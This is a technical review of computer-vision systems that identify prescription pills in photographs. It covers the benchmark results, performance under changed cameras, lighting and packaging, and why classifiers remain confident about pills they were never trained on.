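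The penalty is zero when the different pill is farther away than the same pill by at least the margin m, which the researchers set at 0.5. After training the three networks on all such sets, they used only the sets that still incurred a penalty to train a final network that combines the four sources of information. This focused the final training on look-alike pills and on pictures of one pill that look different because of the lighting.

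Given one side of a pill, the system correctly identified the pill in 68.3% of CURE photographs, compared with 63.7% for the winning system from the 2016 challenge. On the challenge photographs, it scored 65.9%, compared with 53.1% for the winner. Without the imprint reader, its accuracy on CURE fell to 52.2%. Removing the outline lowered accuracy by less than two points.

The imprint reader averages the probability of each character over the whole text region, so the final network receives information about which characters are probably present but not about their order. Two imprints with the same characters in a different order would give it much the same input.

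Ling and colleagues also tested the system on pills kept out of training. It received one photograph of each of five new pills and had to decide which of the five appeared in another photograph. It was right 53.7% of the time on CURE and 64.2% on the challenge photographs, compared with 20% for guessing. Two other methods for learning from few examples did worse.

This is far below ePillID's 92.0%, even though the system had only five pills to choose from. CURE's lighting and backgrounds vary more, and the network was not trained on any pictures of the new pills. The single example may also have shown the other side of the pill, which often has no imprint. The result suggests that one picture of one side may not be enough to identify a new product reliably.

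More recent work uses CURE to prepare models for other tests. *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift* (2026), for example, tests them under changed conditions.

### Reading the imprint and looking it up

Heo, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *An Accurate Deep Learning–Based System for Automatic Pill Identification*, built a system that reads a pill's features and looks them up in a database instead of comparing pictures. One network finds the characters on both sides of the pill, and another identifies its shape, color and form (tablet or capsule). A small language model then corrects the characters and puts them in order, using their positions and the pill's appearance. In the researchers' example, the model turns "IKOIM" into M10 on one side and KI on the other.

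The system compares this description with every entry in the database. Shape, color and form are each worth at most a third of a point, and two measures of how well the imprint matches are each worth at most one point. A pink tablet that the network misclassifies as orange can therefore still rank first if its imprint matches exactly.

Adding a new product to such a system requires only a written description, not a photograph. To test this, the researchers trained the system on 8,000 pills from the South Korean drug regulator's database and tested it on 12,517 others. Its first answer was correct for 85.7% of the test pills. They then trained it further on 1,000 pills from the US National Library of Medicine and tested it on 2,887 others, and it named 74.5% of those correctly.

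Accuracy on the Korean pills fell to 0% when the researchers left the imprint out of the comparison. One likely reason is that the system recognizes 11 shapes, 16 colors and two forms, which allow at most 352 combinations for more than 12,000 pills.

Heo and colleagues attribute the lower US score to the small number of US pills in training. The language model may also have contributed, because it learns what imprints usually look like. It raised accuracy by about 11 points on the Korean pills but only about three on the US ones. It could help even less with tablets that a new manufacturer marks in an unusual way, and it might wrongly change an unfamiliar imprint into a familiar one.

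The system also reads only capital letters, numbers and "mg". The researchers left out other lower-case letters and symbols because they had too few examples of them. US rules allow companies to mark their pills with a logo, which this system could not use.

The test was also easy because the Korean database has one clean picture of each pill, showing both sides, and the system had to read that picture and find the entry it came from. This measures how well the system reads imprints under good conditions. The system also identified 78% of 1,000 user photographs correctly, but those showed pills whose reference images had been in the training set.

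### When the right answer is missing

In ePillID, the right answer is always among the 4,902 reference types, so a system can score perfectly without recognizing that a pill is not listed. The same is true of CURE's five-pill test and the Korean and US database tests, where each pill in a query has a matching entry.

These tests therefore apply only after someone has added the new tablet to the library, which may take hours or weeks. Until then, a matcher still finds a nearest reference image for the tablet, just as a classifier still returns one of its codes. If the tablet is in the wrong vial, the system can catch the error only if the tablet's score against the labeled product falls below the cutoff. The gap between ePillID's two averages gives reason to doubt that a single cutoff would be reliable.

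Researchers could measure this with the data they already have by removing all pictures of some pill types from both the training set and the reference library, then giving the system user photographs of those pills. They would count how often the best match still scored above a cutoff that approves most listed pills. To test verification, they would also need to compare each removed pill with the listed products it most resembles, since it is most likely to be wrongly approved as one of those.

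### Who photographs new products

A matcher can identify only the pills in its reference library, and the public US libraries behind this research have stopped growing. In its 2014 *Call for Participation for Computational Photography Project for Pill Identification (C3PI)*, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) asked manufacturers, repackagers, wholesalers and pharmacies to send in products so that it could photograph every prescription tablet and capsule sold in the United States. The NLM closed the project in 2018 and, according to its *End of the Call for Participation for Computational Photography Project*, would not photograph even the products that companies had already submitted.

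The National Library of Medicine retired Pillbox in January 2021. A library spokesperson told Route Fifty that the aim was to reduce duplication between its services (*NLM Pillbox put out to pasture*, 2021). The Pillbox team also told Beautiful Public Data that the organizations supplying images had stopped sending them and that the information was increasingly out of date (*The Pillbox Database*). The final files remain available for research, but the library warned against using them to identify pills (*NLM to Retire Pillbox on January 29, 2021*, 2020). It directed readers to two other federal services for drug information, neither of which identifies pills.

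ePillID draws on these same collections, so its "new" pills are older products that the researchers held back. It can't show how a system copes with tablets that came on the market after the libraries closed. Commercial lookup websites don't necessarily fill the gap either. Nguyen Thi My, Le and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Pill Image Recognition*, note that such sites may lack the newest and less common medicines.

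South Korea has a more dependable source of images for new pills than the United States. Heo and colleagues report that its regulator updates a database, which includes pill images, whenever it approves a new pill. A US pharmacy or software maker has to get pictures from the manufacturer or a commercial supplier, or take its own.

Reference images are practical to take. Ling and colleagues made theirs from ordinary photographs, partly because they thought professional photography would require too much time and money from manufacturers. A pharmacy could do the same by photographing both sides of tablets from a newly opened bottle. Someone would first have to check the imprint against the manufacturer's description. If the reference image shows the wrong tablet, the system will reject the right one and approve the wrong one in every vial with that label until somebody corrects the library.

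## Tests with different cameras, scenes and packaging

A pharmacy's model can receive unfamiliar images even if the pharmacy never changes suppliers. Replacing a camera, moving the counter closer to a window or packing tablets in bags instead of vials can change how the imprint, color or size appears in a photograph, even though the pill and its NDC stay the same. *High accurate and explainable multi-pill detection framework* (2023) reports that early work on recognizing several pills in one image used only laboratory images with ideal lighting and backgrounds. Several other tests have changed the conditions, though sometimes by less than their descriptions suggest.

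### What changes in the photograph

An imprint pressed into a tablet is usually the same color as the tablet, so it shows up in a photograph only as a thin line of shadow. Light from one side deepens the shadow, while a flash next to the lens can weaken it or cover it with glare. Lighting also changes how the pill's color appears, which matters most when color is the only difference between two strengths. *Effects of Background Colors, Flashes, and Exposure Values* (Cha, Woo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Amaryl, a diabetes drug whose 1 mg, 2 mg and 4 mg tablets are identical except for color.

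A new camera may render colors differently, give each imprint character fewer pixels, and sit at a different height. A 10 mm tablet photographed from 25 cm looks as wide as a 6 mm tablet photographed from 15 cm, and nothing in a close-up of a single pill shows which it is.

The background can change a pill's color in a photograph because a phone usually sets its exposure from the whole picture. On a black surface, the phone may brighten the picture until a pale tablet loses its detail. Backgrounds can also contain objects that look like pills. In the mail-order photographs, unusual backgrounds were more common among the model's errors.

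When pills overlap, one can hide another's imprint and part of its outline, and two tablets may look like one larger tablet. The walls of a container cast shadows and can hold a tablet on its edge, hiding the imprint. Clear plastic reflects light over the imprint. If the medicine is in a bottle or box, the pill isn't visible, and the model can use only the packaging to identify it.

### Light, background and exposure

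Cha and colleagues systematically varied three of these conditions. They trained a network on 19,000 photographs of 19 pills, taken with a Samsung phone in a box lit by LED panels, against a black background and without flash. On new photographs taken in the same box, the network's first answer was right 84.5% of the time, and its first five answers included the right pill 99.9% of the time.

The researchers then photographed the pills under 12 other conditions, combining a black or white background, flash on or off, and three exposure settings. The brightest setting collected four times as much light as the phone would choose automatically, and the darkest a quarter as much. Across these conditions, the first answer was right at most 51.1% of the time, and the first five answers included the right pill at most 78.4% of the time.

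The right pill was among the first five answers for only 26.8% of photographs taken with flash on a black background at the brightest setting. Picking five of the 19 pills at random would include the right one 26.3% of the time. Changing to the darkest setting raised the result to 72.6%, which is consistent with the phone overexposing pills on a black surface.

To measure how far each condition shifted a pill's color, the researchers used a standard color scale with three values: lightness (L), green to red (a) and blue to yellow (b). The size of the shift is the distance between the pill's color in the light box and its color in the new photograph:

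color difference = √[(change in L)² + (change in a)² + (change in b)²]

Accuracy generally rose as this difference fell, except for the darkest photographs on a black background. The researchers think this exception may be because distance on this scale doesn't exactly match how different two colors are, or because imprint and shape also affected the result.

The background mattered even though the network received only the pill, cut out of the picture by software. It presumably changed the exposure or made the software cut along the wrong edge. Other systems also crop the pill first, including one described in *Fast and accurate medication identification* (2019) that learned to find pills from artificial pictures with many backgrounds and kinds of lighting. Cropping removes clutter, but it can't restore an imprint that the flash has washed out.

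These test images came from new conditions, but Cha and colleagues used the same phone throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how a different camera would affect the results.

### Missed pills and misnamed pills

Cha and colleagues' network classified one pill at a time and always gave an answer, so it could only err by misidentifying the pill. A detector that searches a wider picture can also miss a pill, and the two errors have different consequences in dispensing.

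Suppose one amiodarone tablet has fallen into a vial of allopurinol. If the detector misses the stray tablet and identifies the others correctly, the system approves the vial, which is a false accept. Checking the number of tablets could reveal this error, because the detector would have found one too few. If the detector finds the stray tablet but labels it allopurinol, the system also approves the vial, but checking the count would not reveal the error.

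In a correctly filled vial, misnaming a tablet causes a false alarm, but missing one may not matter because the detector still finds others of the same kind. A missed tablet matters more in a dosette box, a pill organizer with a compartment for each dose. A compartment may hold only one tablet of a drug, so if the detector misses it, the system reports that the drug is absent. A pharmacist who looks into the compartment loses only a few seconds, but a staff member who relies on the system may add a second tablet and double the dose.

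### Three hospitals and a laboratory

*Code-Based Versus AutoML Methods for Pill Recognition in Clinical Settings* (Ashraf, Rádli and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test in new settings. The researchers compared YOLO11, a detector they programmed themselves, with three commercial services that train a detector automatically from labeled pictures. They trained all four detectors on 26,880 photographs of 30 common medicines, taken at the University of Pécs in Hungary.

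The researchers first tested the detectors on 1,440 new photographs taken in the same place and in the same way as the earlier ones. Clinical pharmacists at three hospitals then took 480 photographs each, with their own cameras and in their usual workspaces, placing one pill at a time in a dosette box. The researchers kept every picture, however poor. A laboratory at another university added 120 pictures of single pills and 120 of several pills together, using a fixed camera and even lighting.

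The table gives the accuracy of each detector, with the share of pills it missed in parentheses. An answer counted as correct only if both the name and the position were right.

| Test images | YOLO11 | Google Vertex AI | Microsoft Custom Vision | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same setting as training | 80.8% (4%) | 91.6% (2%) | 85.6% (6%) | 84.7% (15%) |
| Kaposvár hospital | 80.6% (8%) | 71.0% (10%) | 62.7% (20%) | 70.6% (24%) |
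| Komló hospital | 79.0% (9%) | 90.0% (4%) | 77.7% (8%) | 77.7% (20%) |
| Pécs hospital | 64.6% (9%) | 65.4% (19%) | 56.0% (19%) | 20.6% (74%) |
| Laboratory, single pills | 40.0% (13%) | 67.5% (14%) | 51.7% (22%) | 43.3% (20%) |
| Laboratory, several pills | 44.1% (19%) | 52.8% (34%) | 33.6% (46%) | 42.0% (24%) |

Accuracy in the familiar setting poorly predicted which detector would work best elsewhere. YOLO11 was the least accurate detector in the familiar setting but the most accurate at Kaposvár, where its accuracy barely fell. When trained on just 1,230 pictures, Google's service reached 94.4% in the familiar setting but only 69.8% at Kaposvár.

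Good photography alone didn't help either. On single pills, three of the four detectors did worse on the evenly lit laboratory pictures than on those from any hospital, apart from Amazon's result at Pécs. The laboratory pictures were unlike the training pictures, even if they were clear. A pharmacy that installs a better camera could therefore see accuracy fall until it retrains the model.

At Pécs, YOLO11's accuracy rose from 22.7% after training on 1,230 pictures to 64.6% with the full set. Google's service scored 79.8% at the same hospital after training on 14,400 pictures, but 65.4% after training on all 26,880. Ashraf and colleagues suspect that the service uses a different kind of network depending on the size of the training set. A pharmacy using such a service would need to repeat its tests after every retraining, even if it had only added pictures.

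Amazon's errors at Pécs were mainly missed pills. YOLO11's errors there are harder to classify because its reported figures seem to conflict. Its overall error rate was 35% and its missed rate 9%, a difference of about 26 percentage points, but its precision was 99%, which implies that almost none of its answers were wrong. The measures probably use different confidence thresholds, in which case the 26-point difference isn't the share of pills it misnamed or located badly.

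All four detectors made familiar errors, most often mixing up small white or off-white tablets, including drugs as different as beta-blockers (for the heart) and anxiolytics (for anxiety).

The camera, the lighting and the person taking the picture all changed from one hospital to the next, so the results can't show which of them caused the drop. To measure the effect of a new camera, a pharmacy could photograph the same filled vials with the old and new cameras on the same day, then compare the model's answers for each pair of pictures.

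### Overlapping pills

Chu, Hirani and colleagues (2026) built the MEDISEG collection, described in *A dataset of medication images with instance segmentation masks*, to give researchers more crowded pictures. They put pills in a dosette box with four rows of seven compartments and photographed it with an iPhone, varying the brightness and angle of the light. They cropped each compartment into a separate picture and traced the outline of every pill by hand, and a second person checked the outlines. The collection has 8,262 pictures of 32 medicines, including several small white tablets of almost the same shape.

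Two detectors were trained on 70% of the pictures, and the reported results come from another 20% of the same pictures, so this was not a test in a new setting. Mean average precision reached 80.1% for the 32 medicines and 99.5% for a simpler set of three. Most of the mistakes in the simpler set involved two pills that are easy to tell apart from above but look nearly the same from the side, which is the view the camera gets when a tablet leans against a compartment wall.

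*Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift*, a March 2026 study by Chu, Tarroni and Li, tested whether training on such pictures prepares a detector for new pills that overlap. They trained one copy of a detector on MEDISEG and another on CURE, whose pictures each show a single pill. They then adapted both copies to five new pills from a third collection, using one, five or ten labeled examples per pill. In this step, they kept the part of the network that extracts visual features fixed and retrained mainly the part that names and locates pills. They tested both adapted copies on 133 pictures of overlapping pills from the third collection.

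The detector proposes regions of the picture that might contain a pill, then labels each one with a pill's name or as background. The table shows what happened to the regions that did contain a pill.

| Earlier training | Examples of each new pill | Named correctly | Missed | Misnamed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE | 1 | 13.1% | 81.6% | 5.3% |
| CURE | 5 | 37.2% | 46.5% | 16.3% |
| CURE | 10 | 55.8% | 34.2% | 10.0% |
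| MEDISEG | 1 | 40.6% | 51.3% | 8.1% |
| MEDISEG | 5 | 62.5% | 24.6% | 12.9% |
| MEDISEG | 10 | 74.0% | 21.0% | 5.0% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two. Facebook's *Source code for detectron2.modeling.roi_heads.fast_rcnn*, part of the software library the researchers used, calculates both rates as shares of the same number of regions, so the remainder should be the share of regions that the detector recognized as a pill but misnamed. The paper, however, defines the missed rate as a share of actual pills, so the column is an estimate.

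The detector missed pills more often than it misnamed them, and Chu, Tarroni and Li conclude that it seldom misnames a pill it has found. But when trained on CURE and given one example, it misnamed about 29% of the regions it recognized as pills, even with only five names to choose from. When trained on MEDISEG instead, it misnamed about 17%. With ten examples, the rates fell to 15% after CURE training and 6% after MEDISEG training.

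The paper claims that overlap reduced the CURE detector's accuracy from 98.9% to 13.1%, but the two figures may not be comparable. The 98.9% is an average over the last 500 of the 2,000 steps in which the detector was learning the new pills, and the software records it while calculating the training penalty. It therefore probably measures accuracy on the few example pictures the detector was learning from, not on new ones. When the detector has more examples to learn in the same number of steps, ten of each pill, this figure falls slightly, to 97.7%, while accuracy on the overlapping pills rises sharply, which also suggests that the first figure describes the training pictures. The researchers set aside 516 ordinary test pictures, but the paper has no table of results for them, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to overlap.

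The comparison between CURE and MEDISEG is more reliable because both detectors were tested on the same 133 pictures. Chu, Tarroni and Li attribute MEDISEG's advantage to its realistic scenes. The labeling may also be a reason, because the box marking the pill's position in CURE surrounds the whole picture, which gave the detector little chance to learn to find a pill within a larger scene. Repeating the experiment with tight boxes around the CURE pills would help separate the two explanations. Repeating it with different examples would also help, since a single picture of each pill may happen to be a good or a bad one, and the paper gives only one result per row.

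The earlier training used images from other settings, but the adaptation examples came from the third collection, as did the test images. This resembles a pharmacy where staff have taken a few labeled pictures with a new camera. Even with ten examples of each pill and the better earlier training, the detector missed about a fifth of the regions containing overlapping pills.

### Counting pills in everyday places

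In *Objective Assessment of Medication Adherence Through Automated Pill Detection* (August 2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested detectors that count pills without identifying them, to check from a phone picture whether a patient was about to take the right number. They trained and tested the detectors on 152 pictures from a public collection, then tested them in new settings on 60 pictures they had taken at home, in an office, in a restaurant and outdoors.

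On the roughly 30 test pictures from the public collection, the detector Faster R-CNN counted the pills correctly in 73% and YOLOv12 in 77%. In the new pictures, the correct dose was four pills, and half of the pictures showed a different number. On these, Faster R-CNN's accuracy was 18% and YOLOv12's was 60%.

The first test measures counting and the second measures whether the system judges the dose correctly, but the second may also have required an exact count. An example in the paper suggests this. Faster R-CNN also judged only 9 of the 30 wrong doses correctly, which would be odd if any number other than four had been enough. If an exact count was required, the drop from 73% to 18% compares similar tasks, although the pictures differed in many ways besides the location.

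Faster R-CNN often marked parts of the background as pills and sometimes missed real ones. YOLOv12 did this less but tended to draw several boxes around one pill when pills were close together, which made the count too high. Liu and colleagues combined the two detectors with a third model, trained on a very large and varied set of pictures, that traces the outline of each suspected pill. Their system merged outlines that overlapped almost completely and rejected shapes that didn't look like pills. The system was right on 55 of the 60 new pictures, compared with 36 for YOLOv12 alone.

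A low count can lead a pharmacy to send back a full container. Extra boxes drawn by the detector are more dangerous, because they can hide a shortage or cancel out a missed stray tablet in the count. None of the 60 pictures was used to test whether the pills were the right medicine.

### Bags, blister packs and bottles

Hospitals also dispense medicines in their packaging. For *A Novel Two-Stage Induced Deep Learning System for Classifying Similar Drugs*, You and Lin (2023) photographed 108 medicines in 12 kinds of packaging, including bottles, ampoules, blister packs and small plastic bags. They used one phone to take 72 pictures of each medicine on the same desk pad, from nine camera angles and at eight rotations, then randomly split the pictures into training and test sets. The test images therefore came from the same setting as the training images, and many were probably near copies of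 them.

A single network identified 98.2% of the test pictures correctly and almost never confused one kind of packaging with another. Its errors were mostly between similar products in the same packaging, and the worst were among four drugs supplied as round white tablets in shiny bags. Over five training runs, the network correctly identified prochlorperazine, a drug for nausea, in only 54 of 110 pictures. It misidentified the drug as Lanoxin, a heart drug, in 26 pictures and as spironolactone, a diuretic, in 30. If someone had put prochlorperazine in bags labeled Lanoxin, a system relying on this network might have approved about one in four of the bags.

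You and Lin added a second step to deal with this. When the first network's answer belonged to a group of look-alikes, the system cropped the picture and passed it to another network trained only on that group. An experienced pharmacist chose the size of the crop. For the bags, the crop was a square 374 pixels wide from the center of a picture 2,992 pixels wide.

The networks receive pictures shrunk to 227 pixels across, so a character 100 pixels tall in the original would be about 8 pixels tall without the crop and about 61 with it. The crop also removed much of the reflection from the bag. Accuracy on the four bagged drugs rose from 70.0% to 91.6%, and overall accuracy rose to 99.4%. Another standard network, EfficientNet-B0, reached 99.2% overall without the second step, so the main gain was on the look-alikes.

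The crop works only if the tablet lies near the middle of the picture, as it did in this carefully arranged test. On a busy counter, the system would have to find the tablet before cropping the picture.

Performance can also depend on which side of the packaging faces the camera. You and Lin describe an earlier study of blister packs in which a detector did slightly better with the back of the pack than the front, because the back usually has more print. If the packaging is opaque, a redesign can make a listed drug as unfamiliar to the model as a new one, even though the tablets are unchanged.

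## Why a network can be confident about a pill it has never seen

A model's confidence often stays high when it is shown a new tablet or a redesigned pack, so the system can't rely on low confidence to identify every vial it should pass to a pharmacist. This is partly due to the formula that produces the confidence score and partly due to what the network learns.

### From scores to confidence

Softmax, the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, always makes them add up to 1, which leaves none for a pill that isn't on the list. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(z(k)), where z(k) is the score for product k, shows what confidence depends on:

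p(k) = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(z(j) − z(k))], where the sum runs over every other product j

Only the differences between scores matter. If every score falls by the same amount, confidence doesn't change at all. Here is a made-up example with a list of three pills:

| Photograph | Score for pill A | Score for pill B | Score for pill C | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 99.7% |
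| An unlisted pill | 6 | 1 | 0 | 99.1% |

All three scores are lower for the unlisted pill, but A's lead over B shrinks only from 6 points to 5. If the pharmacy set its threshold at 99%, the system would name a pill for both photographs.

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) suggests that raw scores fall for new objects because the network's learned features are less active. Softmax hides most of that fall, so some methods for detecting unknown inputs use the raw scores instead.

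A longer list requires a bigger lead to reach the same confidence. If the top product on a list of 345 led each of the others by 5 points, confidence would be only 30%, and reaching 99% would take a lead of about 10.4 points.

Training encourages the network to give the correct product a large lead in score. The usual training penalty for a photograph is −ln p(correct product), which is about 0.0034 for pill A in the table. Doubling all the scores, to 16, 4 and 2, cuts the penalty to 0.000007 without changing the answer. A network that already identifies the pills in its training photographs correctly can therefore keep lowering its penalty by scaling up its scores. The same doubling would raise its confidence in the unlisted pill from 99.1% to 99.99%.

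### Unlisted pills that look like listed ones

An unlisted tablet may have the same color, shape and size as a listed one and be photographed in the same kind of vial under the same light. The network's embedding of that photograph will then be close to its embeddings of the listed tablet's photographs. The last layer calculates each product's score by multiplying the numbers in the embedding by that product's weights and adding up the results, so similar embeddings get similar scores.

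This could produce the scores in the table. Suppose pill A gets 6 of its 8 points from its color and shape and the other 2 from its imprint. An unlisted tablet of the same color and shape, with an imprint the network has never learned, would still get those 6 points.

In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) use the term "familiarity trap" for a network's tendency to confuse a new category with a very similar familiar one, and to do so with high confidence. Their example is a poisonous mushroom that was not in the network's training data but looks like an edible one that was.

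Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show how this happens inside a network. They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dog embeddings overlapped heavily with the cat embeddings. A detector that measured how far each embedding lay from the familiar ones scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

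Better use of the embeddings can't fully solve this. In a larger experiment, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, although a real detector would have no unfamiliar pictures to train on. Even with that help, the classifier couldn't clearly separate the two groups on the harder test sets, because the embeddings had lost some of the information that distinguished them.

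A network that is highly accurate on familiar images can still be confident about unfamiliar ones. Liu, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Learning Large Margin Sparse Embeddings for Open Set Medical Diagnosis*, trained a ResNet-18 on four of eight kinds of blood cell. Before they added their improvements, the network named 98.3% of the familiar cells correctly. But in about 15% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar cell, it was more confident about the unfamiliar cell. Their improvements reduced this to about 11%.

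These results may not carry over exactly to pills. Unlike a dog or a blood cell, a tablet usually has an imprint meant to identify it, and a network that used the imprint well could do better. However, the imprint is often the only visible difference between two pills, and it takes up very little of the picture.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

The camera may also photograph an empty bottle, a gloved hand or the counter. *Evaluation of Various Open-Set Medical Imaging Tasks with Deep Neural Networks* (Ge and Wang, 2021) makes a similar distinction for medical images. A model trained on skin conditions may receive a picture of an unfamiliar skin condition, a picture of an eye or an ordinary snapshot that a patient uploaded by mistake. The snapshot has the least in common with the training pictures, so one might expect the model to be least confident about it.

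*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence can approach 100% on inputs far from its training data. ReLU networks are a common type that includes the ResNets in the pill studies. A ReLU is a step inside the network that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

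The proof relies on the fact that the network's ReLUs divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every score is a straight-line function of the input. If all the pixel values of an input are multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each product's score changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the score with the highest rate moves further and further ahead of the others.

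If there are two listed products and the leading one's score is higher by α, confidence rises from 73% when α is 1 to 99.3% when α is 5 and 99.995% when α is 10, even though the input has not become any more like the leading product.

The theorem requires that no two products have the same formula, apart from a constant, in the region where the input ends up. Hein and colleagues consider this almost certain in a normally trained network. The theorem also requires that pixel values can grow without limit. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs.

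The researchers therefore tested images with brightness values in the normal range. They multiplied random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then brought the result back into that range. Ordinary networks trained on four image collections were still more than 95% confident in at least 98.7% of these pictures. Because the researchers had scaled each picture to produce high confidence, this shows that such pictures are easy to make, but it doesn't show that a pharmacy camera would often take one.

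They also tried to prevent the problem by training networks to give low confidence on noise. The table shows average confidence for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | With extra training on noise |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten familiar kinds | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
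| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of 100 other kinds of things | 76.4% | 76.4% |

With ten possible answers, 10.0% is the lowest confidence the network can have. The extra training solved the problem for noise and greatly reduced it for house numbers, but it didn't lower average confidence on photographs of the 100 other kinds of things, which looked more like the familiar ones. A pharmacy could probably train a model to have low confidence on empty bottles and gloved hands, but this might not lower its confidence much on an unlisted white tablet.

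Some kinds of network don't become confident far from their training data. A radial basis function network scores an input by how close it is to the training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that far from those examples the network spreads its confidence almost evenly over the list. With 345 products, each would get about 0.3%. This wouldn't help with an unlisted tablet that looks like a listed one, because its image would be close to the training examples.

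### What training rewards

Li and colleagues point out that training a network only to tell familiar categories apart does not require it to learn what would distinguish them from anything else. Suppose a pharmacy's list includes just one green triangular tablet. The network can identify it perfectly from its color and shape, without using the imprint. If a different green triangular tablet arrives, the network may identify it as the listed one with very high confidence.

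This could make some of the best results on familiar pills misleading. The mail-order model made no mistakes on triangular, hexagonal and trapezoidal pills, presumably because the list contained so few of them. The network may have had the least need to learn the imprints on those pills.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a network can also lose useful information in its last step. The network may detect a feature but give it a small weight because it does little to separate the familiar categories. The small weight removes information that could have shown the input was new. In the paper's experiments, combining the features from before and after this weighting improved the detection of new categories.

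If the network never detected the feature, there is nothing to recover. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) argues that detectors based only on familiar features will consistently miss objects whose new features the network doesn't capture. An unfamiliar logo on a tablet could be such a feature.

An imprint is especially easy for the network to miss. ResNets average each feature over the whole picture before calculating the scores, so a mark in one small area must produce a strong signal there to have much effect. In a vial, the mark may also be at any angle or hidden under another tablet. Color, by contrast, fills the whole face of every tablet, and the network can use it at almost any angle.

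When two listed pills differ only in their imprint, as the paroxetine tablets marked N3 and N4 do, training does reward attention to the imprint. But the network only needs to learn enough to tell a 3 from a 4, and it might rely on the curved right-hand side of the 3. If the company introduced a strength marked N5, the curve of the 5 could lead the network to identify the tablet as the N3 strength with high confidence.

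To make a network rely less on shared features, Lang and colleagues trained it to distinguish species while discouraging it from learning the broader groups the species belong to. This improved detection of new species closely related to the familiar ones, but by at most 2% on the same kind of measure that Li and colleagues used.

### Why several versions can agree

One way to check a network's answer is to see whether several versions of the network agree. The versions may start from different random numbers or leave out different parts of the network. The later ResNet-34 from Michigan, for example, averages 50 slightly different predictions for each photograph.

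Versions of a network tend to disagree when the training photographs are consistent with more than one answer. If one version relies on color and another on the imprint, they may give different names to an unlisted tablet that has the color of one product and an imprint like another's, and their disagreement would be a useful warning.

But all the versions learn from the same photographs and the same list. If color and shape are enough to identify the green triangular tablet, every version may learn to rely on them. Fifty versions could then each mistake the new green triangle for the old one with about 99% confidence, and the average would also be about 99%. Li and colleagues argue that combining networks fails to solve the basic problem, because the versions still compare only the listed answers. Agreement shows that the training photographs favor one listed product over the others, which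 can be true even when the pill isn't on the list.

### The limits of detecting unknown inputs

A better design might catch more unlisted pills, but no design can catch all of them without some assumption about what they look like. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this limit mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. In their setup, a learning method receives only examples of familiar inputs and must produce a rule that names familiar inputs and flags unfamiliar ones. They call the problem learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the rule's average error approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the assumptions allow.

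Without any assumptions, detecting unfamiliar inputs is not a learnable problem. One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose a listed and an unlisted tablet look identical, and a share s of the photographs with that appearance show the unlisted one. Accepting them all gives an error rate of s, while rejecting them all gives 1 − s, so rejecting is better if s is more than a half. But the training photographs show only the listed tablet, so s can't be estimated from them, however many there are.

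Fang and colleagues found that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Any set of training photographs leaves gaps, and a new picture that falls in a gap could belong to either group. When the groups don't overlap, networks in which every unit connects to all those in the next layer can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

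Digital photographs meet that condition, but this offers little reassurance. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colors, can take 256^150,528 forms, a number with more than 362,000 digits. The guarantee also requires a large enough network, and it applies as the number of examples keeps growing.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, confirmed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. But they showed that detection becomes learnable under a stronger assumption, that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. Their method accepts any input within τ of a training example, because the assumption rules out its being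 unfamiliar, and rejects all others.

This is much like a matcher with a cutoff. To know τ, the pharmacy would have to know how close an unlisted pill could ever come to a listed one. It would also need a suitable measure of distance. If the system compared raw pixels, two photographs of the same tablet under different lights could be farther apart than photographs of an N3 and an N4 under the same light. An embedding is meant to correct this, but the network may not have learned the differences that matter for new pills.

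The theorems concern the worst cases that the assumptions allow, and don't predict how often a particular detector will fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do reasonably well in practice because real data and standard tests have helpful properties. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that detection can be learnable when unfamiliar inputs differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They consider it an open question when detection is possible for inputs similar to familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their paper, finds similar limits when the detector only has to rank inputs by how familiar they are, and advises against expecting one method to work everywhere.

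A pharmacy could reduce the problem by collecting images of every tablet on the national market, including those it doesn't stock. Most tablets that could get into a vial by mistake would then no longer be unknown, though new products and counterfeits still would be.

### Counterfeits and identical pills

If two pills produce the same photograph, a model must give them the same embedding, scores and confidence. Neither more training nor a better method of detecting unknown inputs can change this. The match is harmless when, for example, a repackager sells the original company's tablet under another NDC.

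An image model will approve a counterfeit that copies the real tablet's color, shape, size and imprint well enough, even if it contains the wrong drug, the wrong dose or no drug at all. The barcode check may not help, because a counterfeit that enters the supply in a convincing stock bottle will have the expected code. Detecting such a counterfeit requires evidence from outside the photograph, such as purchase records or a chemical test.

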